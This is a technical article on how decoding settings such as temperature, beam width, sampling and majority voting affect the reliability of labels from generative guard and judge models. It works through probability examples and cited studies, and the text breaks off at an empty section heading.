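# Generative models as classifiers: how temperature, beam width and other decoding settings affect the reliability of their labels

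## How a generative model produces a label

A generative language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text one small unit at a time. To use it as a classifier, someone writes an instruction that names a set of categories, adds the text to be classified, and takes the model's continuation as the label, which people also call a verdict in safety settings. The label depends on the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations and on the decoding settings, which control how those probabilities become text. The most familiar decoding settings are temperature and beam width.

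Conventional text classifiers learn from labelled examples, which take time and money to collect. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, say the main attraction of language models is that they need few examples or none, provided that someone can state the categories in ordinary language. Their models did text annotation that researchers would otherwise do by hand, deciding which article abstracts belonged in medical literature reviews on 15 groups of drugs. In safety work, the most common classifier of this type is the guard model, which labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe so that a chat service can allow or block them. A judge model grades or labels another model's output in an evaluation, for instance by deciding whether that model refused a harmful request or complied. One model can fill both roles. *SalamahBench* (2026),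 a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, uses the guard model Qwen3Guard, whose output includes a label for whether the evaluated model refused.

### From prompt to verdict

Llama Guard, a guard model that Meta released in December 2023, is an old but clear example because its verdict is a single word. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) use a short conversation in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant tells them to steal one from the zoo. The guard model receives this conversation inside a longer prompt, which also contains a numbered list of unsafe categories, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the assistant's, and a required output format. The first line of the output must read "safe" or "unsafe", and a second line must list any violated categories. The user's question is safe, but the assistant's reply is unsafe under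 the category of criminal planning.

Before the model can process the prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(v) is the score of token v, then

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

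where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. All the results are positive and they add up to 1. In Llama Guard's tokenizer "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so one such distribution settles the verdict. The decoding procedure picks a token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the position after that, until it produces a special end token. A small program finally reads the first line of the output, and the service blocks the reply or lets it through.

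Suppose that for the assistant's reply only three tokens have scores worth counting (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unsafe" | 3.0 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.547 |
| "safe" | 2.0 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.331 |
| "I" | 0.0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.122 |

The column for T = 1 is the plain softmax. The margin is the difference between the scores of the two highest-scoring labels, here 1.0. An item is borderline if its margin is small. The third token represents an answer that doesn't start with a label, such as "I cannot determine".

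### The decoding settings

Temperature is the number T by which the software divides every score before the softmax:

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T).

A low T concentrates probability on the top token and a high T spreads it out, as the table shows. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software commonly treats that setting as greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and gives "unsafe" in the example. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023), an early guide for political scientists who label opinions in text, recommends temperature 0 for classification because labels should be reproducible. In practice, some variation between runs can remain even at this setting.

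Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. At T = 1 a sampled run would label the tiger reply "safe" about one time in four, and at T = 0.5 about one time in eight. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from that group. At T = 1, the draw is between "unsafe" and "safe" if p = 0.9, but if p = 0.7 only "unsafe" remains, so the draw is no longer random. Top-k sampling is similar but keeps a fixed number of tokens.

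At each step, beam search extends every partial output it has kept by every possible next token, ranks the results by total probability, and keeps the best b. The number b is the beam width, and a width of 1 is greedy decoding. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that greedy decoding can miss a very probable word that comes after a less probable one. Beam search reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. According to Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a width of 2 to 5 is usually enough, and sampling has become more common than beam search for open-ended text.

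Length affects any method that compares whole outputs, because the probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and each extra token can only lower it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "very positive", a two-token label that competes against one-token labels. Suppose "very" has probability 0.5 and "positive" after it has 0.9, while "positive" on its own has 0.48. The longer label then has probability 0.45 and loses to the shorter one. A length penalty adjusts an output's score for its number of tokens. The simplest one divides the logarithm of the probability by the token count, which gives about −0.40 for "very positive" and −0.73 for "positive", so the longer label scores higher. A milder rule, which Google introduced for machine translation, divides the logarithm by ((5 + n)/6)^α, where n is the number of tokens.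 *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) applies this rule to labels with α = 0.6.

### How a conventional classifier differs

A conventional neural classifier ends in a classification head, one or more layers that output a probability for each class. The program then picks the class with the highest probability or compares a probability with a threshold. The classifier generates no text, so it has no decoding step, and sampling temperature, top-p and beam width don't apply. The online moderation services that Inan and colleagues used as baselines mostly work this way from the customer's side, taking a message and returning a probability for each category. To get a single verdict from these services, Inan and colleagues used the highest category score.

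The contrast depends little on the network's size or origin. Qwen3Guard, for example, exists in both forms. The generative version writes its verdict as text once a response is complete. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the streaming version as having two classification heads, one for the user's prompt and one that labels each token of the response as the assistant produces it.

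### Reading the label

Anyone using a generative model as a classifier has to choose how to convert its output into a category. The three common methods, called label readouts, differ in how decoding settings can affect the label.

The most common method is parsing generated text. The model answers freely, and a program searches the answer for an expected word or pattern. Cook and Song search for the longest label first because "positive" also occurs inside "very positive". A simple search for "safe" would likewise match "unsafe". Some guard models generate reasoning before the verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) ran one of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, with its reasoning set to medium, and took the label, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, from the final part of the output. With these models, the decoding settings also affect every token of the reasoning, and different reasoning may lead to a different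 verdict.

A second method restricts the output to the allowed labels. At each step, the software rules out every token that could not continue an allowed label, so the answer is always valid. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) tested this on four small Qwen models that gave two-way sentiment labels to film reviews. The restriction left accuracy unchanged in three models and raised it by 0.2 percentage points in the fourth. Cook and Song caution more generally that if a model was about to begin with "Answer:" or a bullet point, the restriction forces it to choose among tokens that all had very low probability, and its choice may not match the label it would have given freely.

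The remaining option is to compare label probabilities without generating any text. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without training examples, gives each label a one-character code, runs the model once over the prompt, applies the softmax to the scores of those codes alone, and picks the label with the highest probability. In the tiger example, applying the softmax to only "unsafe" and "safe" excludes the token "I" and gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. A word can have several spellings as a token, such as "Yes" and "yes", so *Granite Guardian* (2024), the report on an earlier guard model, adds up the probabilities of all variants of each answer that appear among the top-ranked tokens. This method requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider gives. Proboszcz and Cichosz, writing in March 2026, describe GPT-4.1 as the last OpenAI series that offered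 them through the company's interface.

Sometimes no label can be parsed from a model's answer. In one of Proboszcz and Cichosz's runs, a model that should have answered yes or no instead generated a comment that the abstract did not explicitly mention the drug group, a request for the full article, and the final answer "Maybe". Proboszcz and Cichosz counted such answers as "no", the majority class in all 15 datasets, while Cook and Song count them as errors. Such answers were rare in both studies. They made up at most 0.03% for any combination of dataset and prompt in Proboszcz and Cichosz's first set of experiments, and between 0.01% and 0.22% across the Gemma 4 family in Cook and Song's, with the highest rate for the smallest model. Rates can be far higher when the required format is harder. Burnham asked three models to reason first and then fill in a template; GPT-4 always complied,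 GPT-3.5 did so 98.8% of the time, and the small open model Zephyr 7B never did. For a guard model, the default treatment of unreadable verdicts matters more than their rate suggests, because it determines whether the message goes through.

A correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) asked language models to answer short arithmetic problems with just a number. Qwen2.5-3B always did so, but the number was correct in about 12% of cases.

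### Repeatability, accuracy, calibration and robustness

A classifier can be reliable in several senses, and a good result in one is weak evidence of reliability in the others. The table below gives invented results for three guard models on the same 100 messages, 50 of them unsafe. Models A and C normally use greedy decoding, and Model B normally samples at T = 0.3. Each model labels every message ten times at its normal setting, and the figures for sensitivity, false positives and accuracy come from the first run. The last column shows how many labels change when A and C switch to sampling at T = 0.3 and B switches to greedy decoding.

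| Model | Flip rate over ten runs | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Unsafe among 20 messages given 0.8 | Labels changed by the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% (20 of 50) | 30% (15 of 50) | 55% | 10 | 0 of 100 |
| B | 12% | 90% (45 of 50) | 10% (5 of 50) | 90% | 16 | 4 of 100 |
| C | 0% | 90% (45 of 50) | 10% (5 of 50) | 90% | 20 | 18 of 100 |

Repeatability means getting the same label for the same input under the same settings. The flip rate is the share of items that receive more than one label across repeated runs. More runs give a rare second label more chances to appear, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without the number of runs. A single run cannot reveal any flips. Grover, for example, ran greedy decoding once per problem and assumed it was consistent.

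Model A gives each message the same label in all ten runs, but it misses 30 of the 50 unsafe messages every time. Finding these errors requires comparing its labels with correct ones, because more runs would not reveal them.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, can mislead when one class is rare. In Proboszcz and Cichosz's data on opioids, 2.4% of the abstracts qualified for the review, so a program that always answered "no" would be 97.6% accurate but find none of them. Two narrower measures help avoid this problem: sensitivity, the share of truly unsafe items that the classifier labels unsafe, and the false-positive rate, the share of truly safe items that it labels unsafe. When a readout yields a probability, users can also trade sensitivity against the false-positive rate by moving the decision threshold.

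A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the messages it scores at 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be unsafe. Model B meets this with 16 out of 20, while model A is overconfident and model C is underconfident. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups items by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. If a user has only a label and treats it as certain, the calibration error equals the error rate. In Cook and Song's results, greedy decoding restricted to the allowed labels had a mean accuracy of 0.723 and so a calibration error of 0.277. Token probabilities can also be poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guard models of that time on an input consisting of a single space, and many were highly confident that it was safe.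 When the input was only the word "unsafe", many were confident that it was unsafe.

Robustness to a change of settings differs from repeatability, which is measured with the settings fixed. Model B labels some messages differently from run to run, but only 4 of its labels change when it switches to greedy decoding. Model C would pass tests of repeatability and accuracy at its normal setting, but 18 of its 100 labels would change if an engineer edited one number in a configuration file.

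## What temperature can and cannot change: the derivation

When a label is a single token, temperature cannot change which label is most probable. It only changes how often sampling returns a different label. If the model writes reasoning before the label, however, lowering the temperature can change which label is most probable.

### Labels of one token

Dividing two scores by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger, and the softmax gives higher scores higher probabilities, so the order of the labels is the same at every temperature above 0. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches 0. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the softmax and greedy decoding from one formula, in which each decoding step balances a high expected score against spreading probability over many tokens. Temperature is the weight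 on spreading. At a weight of zero, all the probability goes to the top token. If two tokens tie for the top score, the software needs a rule for choosing between them.

Temperature can also be applied directly to probabilities, with no need for the scores. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that if label i has probability p(i) at T = 1, its probability at temperature T is

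p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all labels j. They prove that the uncertainty of a one-step label never falls as T rises, whether one measures it by entropy or by most other common measures. They also prove that temperature is special in this respect. Other ways of recalibrating a classifier multiply the scores by a matrix and add constants, and among all such linear methods temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the leading label.

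*The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) applies the order-preservation result to judge models and infers that temperature mainly affects variance and reproducibility, with little effect on average accuracy. The claim about accuracy doesn't follow from the mathematics. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one has probability 0.60 at T = 1. A single sampled run is then right 60% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.1. If the correct label instead has probability 0.40 at T = 1, the same change in temperature lowers accuracy from 40% to 2%. Average accuracy over a dataset stays the same only if these gains and losses cancel.

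The share of items that receive each label can change too. Suppose 50 of 100 messages each have a 0.98 probability of the label "safe", and the other 50 each have a 0.60 probability of "unsafe". Greedy decoding labels 50 messages unsafe, while sampling at T = 1 labels about 31 unsafe. Each label is less certain at T = 1, but the overall split is more uneven. Mattei and Loureiro warn of this effect in general terms, and it matters to anyone who uses a classifier to estimate how common unsafe messages are.

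Thresholds need similar care if the software applies the temperature before it reports probabilities. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes in which the top class has probability 0.45 for image A and 0.40 for image B. At T = 0.3 these become 0.594 and 0.771, so B becomes the more confident prediction. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that this reordering cannot happen with only two labels, but the probabilities still change. For example, at T = 0.2, a message's probability of being unsafe rises from 0.60 to 0.88, which puts it over a threshold of 0.8.

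### How often two runs disagree

Let p be the probability of "safe" and 1 − p the probability of "unsafe", and run the classifier twice on the same message. The runs disagree if the first gives "safe" and the second "unsafe", which has probability p(1 − p), or if they come out the other way round, which has the same probability. The chance of disagreement is therefore

2p(1 − p).

The chance that two independent samples for the same input give different labels is highest, at 50%, when the two labels are equally probable. With more than two possible outputs, the chance is 1 minus the sum of their squared probabilities.

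Temperature affects how often two runs disagree by changing p. For an item with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, setting T = 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.36/0.52 = 0.69 and 0.31. Two runs then disagree 2 × 0.69 × 0.31 = 43% of the time. The table repeats this calculation for three items.

| Label probabilities at T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.1 |
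|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 30% | 9.5% | 0.6% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 49% | 48% | 43% | 21% | 3% |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 nearly eliminates disagreement on the clearest item and barely affects the other two. This is because the ratio between two label probabilities equals exp(margin/T), so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the margin, and a margin near zero stays near zero when doubled. Even at T = 0.1, which many users would regard as practically deterministic, the label for the 0.51 item is still close to a coin toss.

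The flip rate, the chance that n runs produce both labels, grows with n. It is 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n, which equals 2p(1 − p) when n = 2. For the 0.60 item at T = 0.1, the flip rate is 3% over two runs and 16% over ten.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are identical in every run, which real systems do not guarantee.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Changing the temperature preserves the order of token probabilities, but this carries over to labels only if each label corresponds to one token. A difference in capitalization is enough to violate that condition. Suppose the tokens "unsafe" and "Unsafe" each have probability 0.3 and "safe" has 0.4. A program that ignores capitalization records the label "unsafe" in 60% of runs at T = 1, in only 32% at T = 0.2, and never under greedy decoding, which always produces "safe".

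Reasoning creates the same problem on a much larger scale, because a great many different texts can end in the same verdict. If r stands for a reasoning path, meaning one complete text that the model might write before its verdict on message x, then

P(label | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(label | r, x),

where the sum runs over all possible paths. Greedy decoding follows a single path and ignores the rest. Consider a guard model with four possible paths that split at their first token. One has probability 0.4 and ends in "safe". The other three have probability 0.2 each and end in "unsafe". The model's total probability for "unsafe" is 0.6, but greedy decoding takes the path with probability 0.4 and returns "safe" every time. Its repeatability is perfect, and its label is the one that the model's own probabilities make less likely.

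| Temperature | Probability of "safe" | Leading label | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | unsafe | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | safe | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | safe | 16% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | safe | 0% |

The leading label changes at about T = 0.63, where the one probable path has the same weight as the three less probable ones combined. The calculation would be the same if the labels were exchanged, and a low temperature would then produce "unsafe" even though most of the probability was on "safe".

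Real reasoning can branch at hundreds of points, and the software applies the temperature separately at each one. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) writes the resulting probability of a path as a product of sharpened token probabilities, each rescaled using only the alternatives at that step. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole paths. Low-temperature sampling doesn't account for what comes later, so it can favour a token that leads to many improbable continuations over one that leads to a single very probable continuation.

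*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates the consequence with a toy model adding 2 and 2. The model starts by either guessing (probability 0.6) or planning (probability 0.4), and planning followed by calculation gives the right answer 95% of the time. Guessing is less likely to succeed, but by the formula above, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.2 raises its share from 60% to 88%.

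Lowering the temperature can make the verdict less repeatable. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that produces two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. If it is 1, the second is also 1 with probability 0.51, but if it is 0, the second is almost certainly 0. They show that as the temperature falls, the entropy of the whole output falls, then rises, then falls again. If the first token represents the reasoning and the second the verdict, two runs disagree on the verdict 39% of the time at T = 1 and 46% of the time at T = 0.1, because the lower temperature sends more runs down the branch where the verdict is nearly a coin toss. The most common verdict at T = 1 is 0, in 73.5% of runs, but greedy decoding returns 1. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often real language models behave like this.

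### Majority voting

Sampling gives an estimate of the sum over reasoning paths, which are too numerous to list. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard method, which is to sample many reasoning paths for a question, discard the reasoning, and return the most frequent final answer. More probable paths appear more often in the sample, so each sampled path can count as one vote.

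The number of votes needed depends on how close the item is. If the leading label has probability 0.6 and the samples are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance that it wins a majority:

| Votes | Chance that the 0.60 label wins | Chance that two separate votes disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 5 | 68% | 43% |
| 25 | 85% | 26% |

A majority vote over five samples makes the label for this item about as repeatable as lowering the temperature to 0.5 would for a one-token label. If a label has probability 0.51, a majority vote over 25 samples returns it only 54% of the time.

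In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues took 40 samples per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 and compared the majority answer with the greedy one. Majority voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of that time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions are closer to a two-way label. The models tested are now obsolete, but the results show that the greedy answer can differ from the majority answer often enough to affect accuracy substantially.

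Voting converges on the model's most probable label, whether or not that label is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote can succeed even if the model is right only 30% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are spread over many values. This can happen with a mathematics problem, but not with a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", where only one wrong answer is possible. If the correct label has probability 0.4, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 25 samples is right only 15% of the time.

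The temperature of the samples still matters because it changes the probabilities that the vote estimates. In the four-path example, a vote over many samples returns "unsafe" at T = 1 and "safe" at T = 0.5. Voting also does not remove variation from other sources, such as the wording of the prompt. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

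### Why a low temperature may not make an evaluation more precise

Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to remove noise from a model's average score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues against doing so for that purpose. An average score is uncertain because the test items are a sample from all the items that could have been in the test, and also because the model's answer to each item may vary. Miller expresses this as

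Var(average) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where n is the number of items, x is an item's mean score over many runs, and σ² is the variance of single answers around that mean. Repeated runs reduce only the σ² part. Greedy decoding removes it completely, but can increase Var(x).

Miller's example is a true-or-false test with one-token answers, in which the probability of a correct answer is spread uniformly from 0 to 1 across the items. At T = 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. At T = 0, items with a probability above 0.5 always score 1 and those below 0.5 always score 0, so the average σ² falls to 0 but Var(x) triples to 1/4. With one answer per item, the two terms sum to 1/4 at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature does not make the evaluation more precise.

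At T = 1 the evaluator can reduce the total variance to 1/12 + 1/(6K) by asking each question K times. Four answers per item halve the original variance, but no number of repeats can take it below 1/12. At T = 0 further runs return the same labels, so the variance stays at 1/4. On a test of 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.1 percentage points at T = 0 and approaches ±1.8 at T = 1 as K increases.

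Greedy decoding can also shift the average score. Miller considers items whose probabilities of a correct answer are spread uniformly from 1/3 to 1. The mean score at T = 1 is 2/3. Three quarters of the items lie above 0.5, so at T = 0 the mean rises to 3/4, and the variance of the item means grows from 1/27 to 3/16. A distribution from 0 to 1 with density 2p produces the same shift in the mean. With 1,000 items, the shift is about six times the standard error at T = 0, so the greedy score would look precise but be far from the model's average at T = 1. These examples depend on the order-preservation result. If the model reasons first, greedy decoding can turn an item with a mean score of 0.6 into a 0, as the four-path example shows.

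When the model answers without reasoning, Miller recommends scoring each item by the probability of the correct token, which removes the variation between answers without changing the temperature. When the model does reason, he recommends averaging several answers per item. *GYROval* repeats his warning for a setting where neither of two options is correct and the score is the share of answers on one side, although Didenko and colleagues attribute the changes from both of his examples to just one of them. They also mention a separate argument for repeated sampling, from the Stochastic CHAOS framework, that a single deterministic run can hide low-probability behaviour.

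Miller makes an exception for evaluations meant to study the model at the new temperature, and this exception covers many safety classifiers. If a service runs its guard model with greedy decoding, its users experience the error rate under greedy decoding, and an evaluation at T = 1 would measure a different classifier. His objection applies when an evaluator lowers the temperature of a model that people will use at a higher one.

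### When greedy decoding is the most accurate choice

Whether greedy decoding is more accurate than sampling depends on calibration. For example, a model might give two labels probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 on a set of items. If these match how often each label is right, greedy decoding is right 60% of the time and sampling at T = 1 is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If the true frequencies are reversed, greedy decoding is right 40% of the time and sampling 48%.

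Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, turn this idea into a theorem about models that answer questions on images. Let q(a) be the model's probability for answer a, and let a₁ be the answer with the highest probability, which they assume greedy decoding returns. ECE₁ is the average gap between the model's probability for a₁ and the chance that a₁ is correct. ECEₛ is the same average for answers drawn by a sampling method. Greedy decoding is at least as accurate as the sampling method if

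E[q(a₁) − q(a)] ≥ ECE₁ + ECEₛ,

where a is a sampled answer. The proof is short. The accuracy of sampling is at most its average confidence plus ECEₛ, and the accuracy of greedy decoding is at least its average confidence minus ECE₁. When the gap in confidence covers both errors, greedy decoding cannot do worse.

The theorem also offers an alternative condition based on the Brier score, a measure of squared calibration error:

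E[q(a₁) − (1 + q(a)²)/(2q(a))] − ECE₁ + BSₛ/2 ≥ 0.

Here BSₛ is the average of (q(a) − p(a))²/q(a) over sampled answers, and p(a) is the chance that a is correct. Substituting this definition shows that the left side is never positive, and is zero only for a model that is always certain and always right. In practice, therefore, the theorem depends on the confidence gap.

That condition is strict for two-way labels. When a model samples between two labels at T = 1, the average confidence gap is at most 0.125, reached when the leading label has probability 0.75. The two calibration errors must therefore add up to less than 0.125 for the condition to hold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because greedy decoding is more accurate than sampling on a two-label item whenever the leading label is right more than half the time.

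Chen and colleagues propose estimating the condition on a small labelled set before choosing a decoding method. They tested this for top-k sampling with 200 questions from ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. The condition's left side minus its right was positive for every k from 2 to 5, which correctly predicted that greedy decoding would do better on separate questions. But the estimates don't fit the theorem's definitions. The value for k = 1, where sampling and greedy decoding coincide, was −0.5455, which implies an ECE₁ of about 0.27. With an error that large, the value for k = 2 should be negative, because the confidence gap between two sampled answers cannot exceed 0.125, but the paper reports 0.047. Chen and colleagues describe their calibration errors elsewhere as specific to each rank, so they may have compared the top answer with the k-th answer alone. If so, the test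 doesn't show that the theorem's condition holds for top-k sampling.

Their accuracy results don't depend on this check. They compared greedy decoding with six sampling methods on three models, three benchmarks and three temperatures. In 24 of the 27 combinations, greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than the standard deviation over four random seeds. On ChartQA, for example, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.12% with greedy decoding and 81.13% with the best sampling method. Sampling won once, when LLaVA-1.5 answered the university-level questions of MMMU and scored 35.67% with top-p sampling and 34.78% with greedy decoding. LLaVA-1.5 was also less well calibrated on its top answers. On MMLU, a text-only multiple-choice test, greedy decoding scored 73.21% and the best sampling method at T = 1 scored 72.50%.

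These models answered without reasoning, as the theorem's assumption about a₁ requires. With reasoning, greedy decoding may not return the most probable answer. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested a mixed procedure on the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which generates the reasoning by sampling or beam search and then chooses the final answer greedily. Once the reasoning is fixed, greedy decoding again picks the highest-scoring one-token answer. On MMMU, fully greedy decoding scored 54.11%. Sampled reasoning with a greedy answer scored between 54.22% and 55.33%, depending on the sampling method, and beam-search reasoning with a greedy answer scored 60.92%. The theorem compares greedy decoding only with methods that sample a single output, so its guarantee does not cover comparisons with beam search or majority voting.

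## What beam width can change: the derivation

Beam width can change a label only if the label has more than one token. A wider beam can then find a more probable sequence that doesn't begin with the most probable token. This isn't always an improvement for a classifier, because the verdict in that sequence can be less probable overall.

### When beam width has no effect

For a one-token output, beam search returns the most probable token, and b only determines how many lower-ranked tokens the search stores. For the tiger reply, where "unsafe" had a probability of 0.705, the label would be "unsafe" whether the beam width was 1 or 100.

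This holds only if the output ends after one token. A model usually produces an end token after its answer, and the search counts that token's probability too. Suppose "unsafe" has probability 0.55 and "safe" has 0.45. After "unsafe" the model ends its answer 70% of the time and otherwise adds a full stop, while after "safe" it ends 95% of the time. As complete answers, "unsafe" then has probability 0.385 and "safe" has 0.428. Greedy decoding returns "unsafe", but beam search with a width of 2 returns "safe". An engineer can avoid this by limiting the output to one token or by reading the label from the first token's scores.

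### Beam search step by step

Classifier chains, a method from 2009 for giving one item several yes-or-no labels, provide a small example of the search. A chain runs one classifier per label in a fixed order, and each classifier receives the earlier labels as extra input. The probability of a complete set of L labels for item x is

P(y₁, …, y_L | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_(L−1)).

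A language model multiplies token probabilities in the same way, so a guard model that lists every category a message violates has a similar search problem.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classifier Chains* (Poggi and Read, 2026) gives an example with three labels. Greedy search finds a label set with probability 0.252 but misses one with probability 0.288, because that set's first label has a probability of only 0.4. The table shows how beam search finds the more probable set. The probabilities after the first step are illustrative, but they reproduce the published totals.

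| Step | Partial label sets and their probabilities | Kept at b = 1 | Kept at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: 0.6; 0: 0.4 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 2, extending 1 | 10: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42; 11: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, extending 0 | 01: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36; 00: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | (not reached) | 01 |
| 3, extending 10 | 101: 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.252; 100: 0.42 × 0.4 = 0.168 | 101 | |
| 3, extending 01 | 010: 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.288; 011: 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072 | (not reached) | 010 |

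At the first step, greedy search discards every set that begins with 0 and cannot return to them. A search with a width of 2 still holds 01 after the second step, although 10 is ahead. At the third step, 01 overtakes 10. The two searches' results differ in all three labels.

Search methods for classifier chains differ mainly in how many label sets they examine. Greedy search follows one path. Exhaustive search computes the probability of all 2^L sets. In *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning*, Teisseyre (2016) considers this feasible for up to about 15 labels. Beam search lies between the two. Its computation grows in proportion to b × L, and with no limit on b, it is exhaustive. *Classifier Chains*, a review by Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019), also lists A* search and ε-approximate search, a depth-first search that abandons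 improbable branches. Monte Carlo methods draw label sets at random from the chain and return the most probable set drawn.

A wider beam can return a less probable output than a narrower one, unless it is wide enough to keep every partial output. Suppose a model begins with token A (probability 0.51) or token B (0.49). The best continuation of A has probability 0.4 and is followed by an ending with probability 1, so the complete output has probability 0.204. B splits evenly at each of the next two steps, so each of its outputs has probability 0.1225. After two tokens, the two partial outputs from B have probability 0.245 each, and the best from A has 0.204. A beam of width 2 therefore drops A and returns an output with probability 0.1225, while greedy decoding returns the one with 0.204. A beam of width 3 keeps A and also returns the output with 0.204. If the output from A ends in "unsafe"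 and those from B end in "safe", the label is "unsafe" at width 1, "safe" at width 2 and "unsafe" again at width 3.

### Which errors the most probable label set avoids

Finding the most probable label set is the right goal only under exact match, which counts a prediction as correct only when every label in it is correct. *Efficient Monte Carlo Methods for Multi-Dimensional Learning with Classifier Chains* (Read, Martino and Luengo, 2012) reports the general result that the most probable set minimises exact-match errors. Choosing the most probable value of each label separately instead minimises the Hamming loss, which is the share of individual labels that are wrong.

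An example from Teisseyre has just two labels. The first is 1 with probability 0.6. If it is 1, the second label is equally likely to be 1 or 0, and if it is 0, the second is 1 with probability 0.9. The four possible sets have these probabilities:

| First label | Second label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

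The most probable set is 0 and 1, which greedy search misses. If the model's probabilities are accurate, both labels in this set are right 36% of the time, compared with 30% for 1 and 1. But the first label is 1 with probability 0.6, and the second is 1 with probability 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66, so predicting 1 and 1 gets an average of 63% of individual labels right, compared with 53% for the most probable set.

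The same trade-off appears in Poggi and Read's results on Yeast, a biology dataset with 14 labels per item. Exhaustive search predicted the complete label set correctly (an exact match) for 26.9% of items and greedy search for 23.8%, but greedy search got slightly more individual labels right, 81.4% against 80.9%. On the four other datasets where exhaustive search finished, its exact-match score was 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points higher than greedy search's, while the share of correct individual labels barely differed. Exhaustive search did not finish on the datasets with 19 and 27 labels, where a Monte Carlo search with 1,000 samples per item raised exact match from 49.8% to 53.3% and from 87.3% to 95.7%.

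More thorough search helps only as far as the model's probabilities are right. On a dataset of flag images, one of Poggi and Read's less thorough tree searches had an exact-match score of 15.7%, while exhaustive search had 13.9%. With only 194 images, the difference may be noise, but a less thorough search can in principle do better by missing a set of labels that the model wrongly ranks first.

### A verdict split across categories

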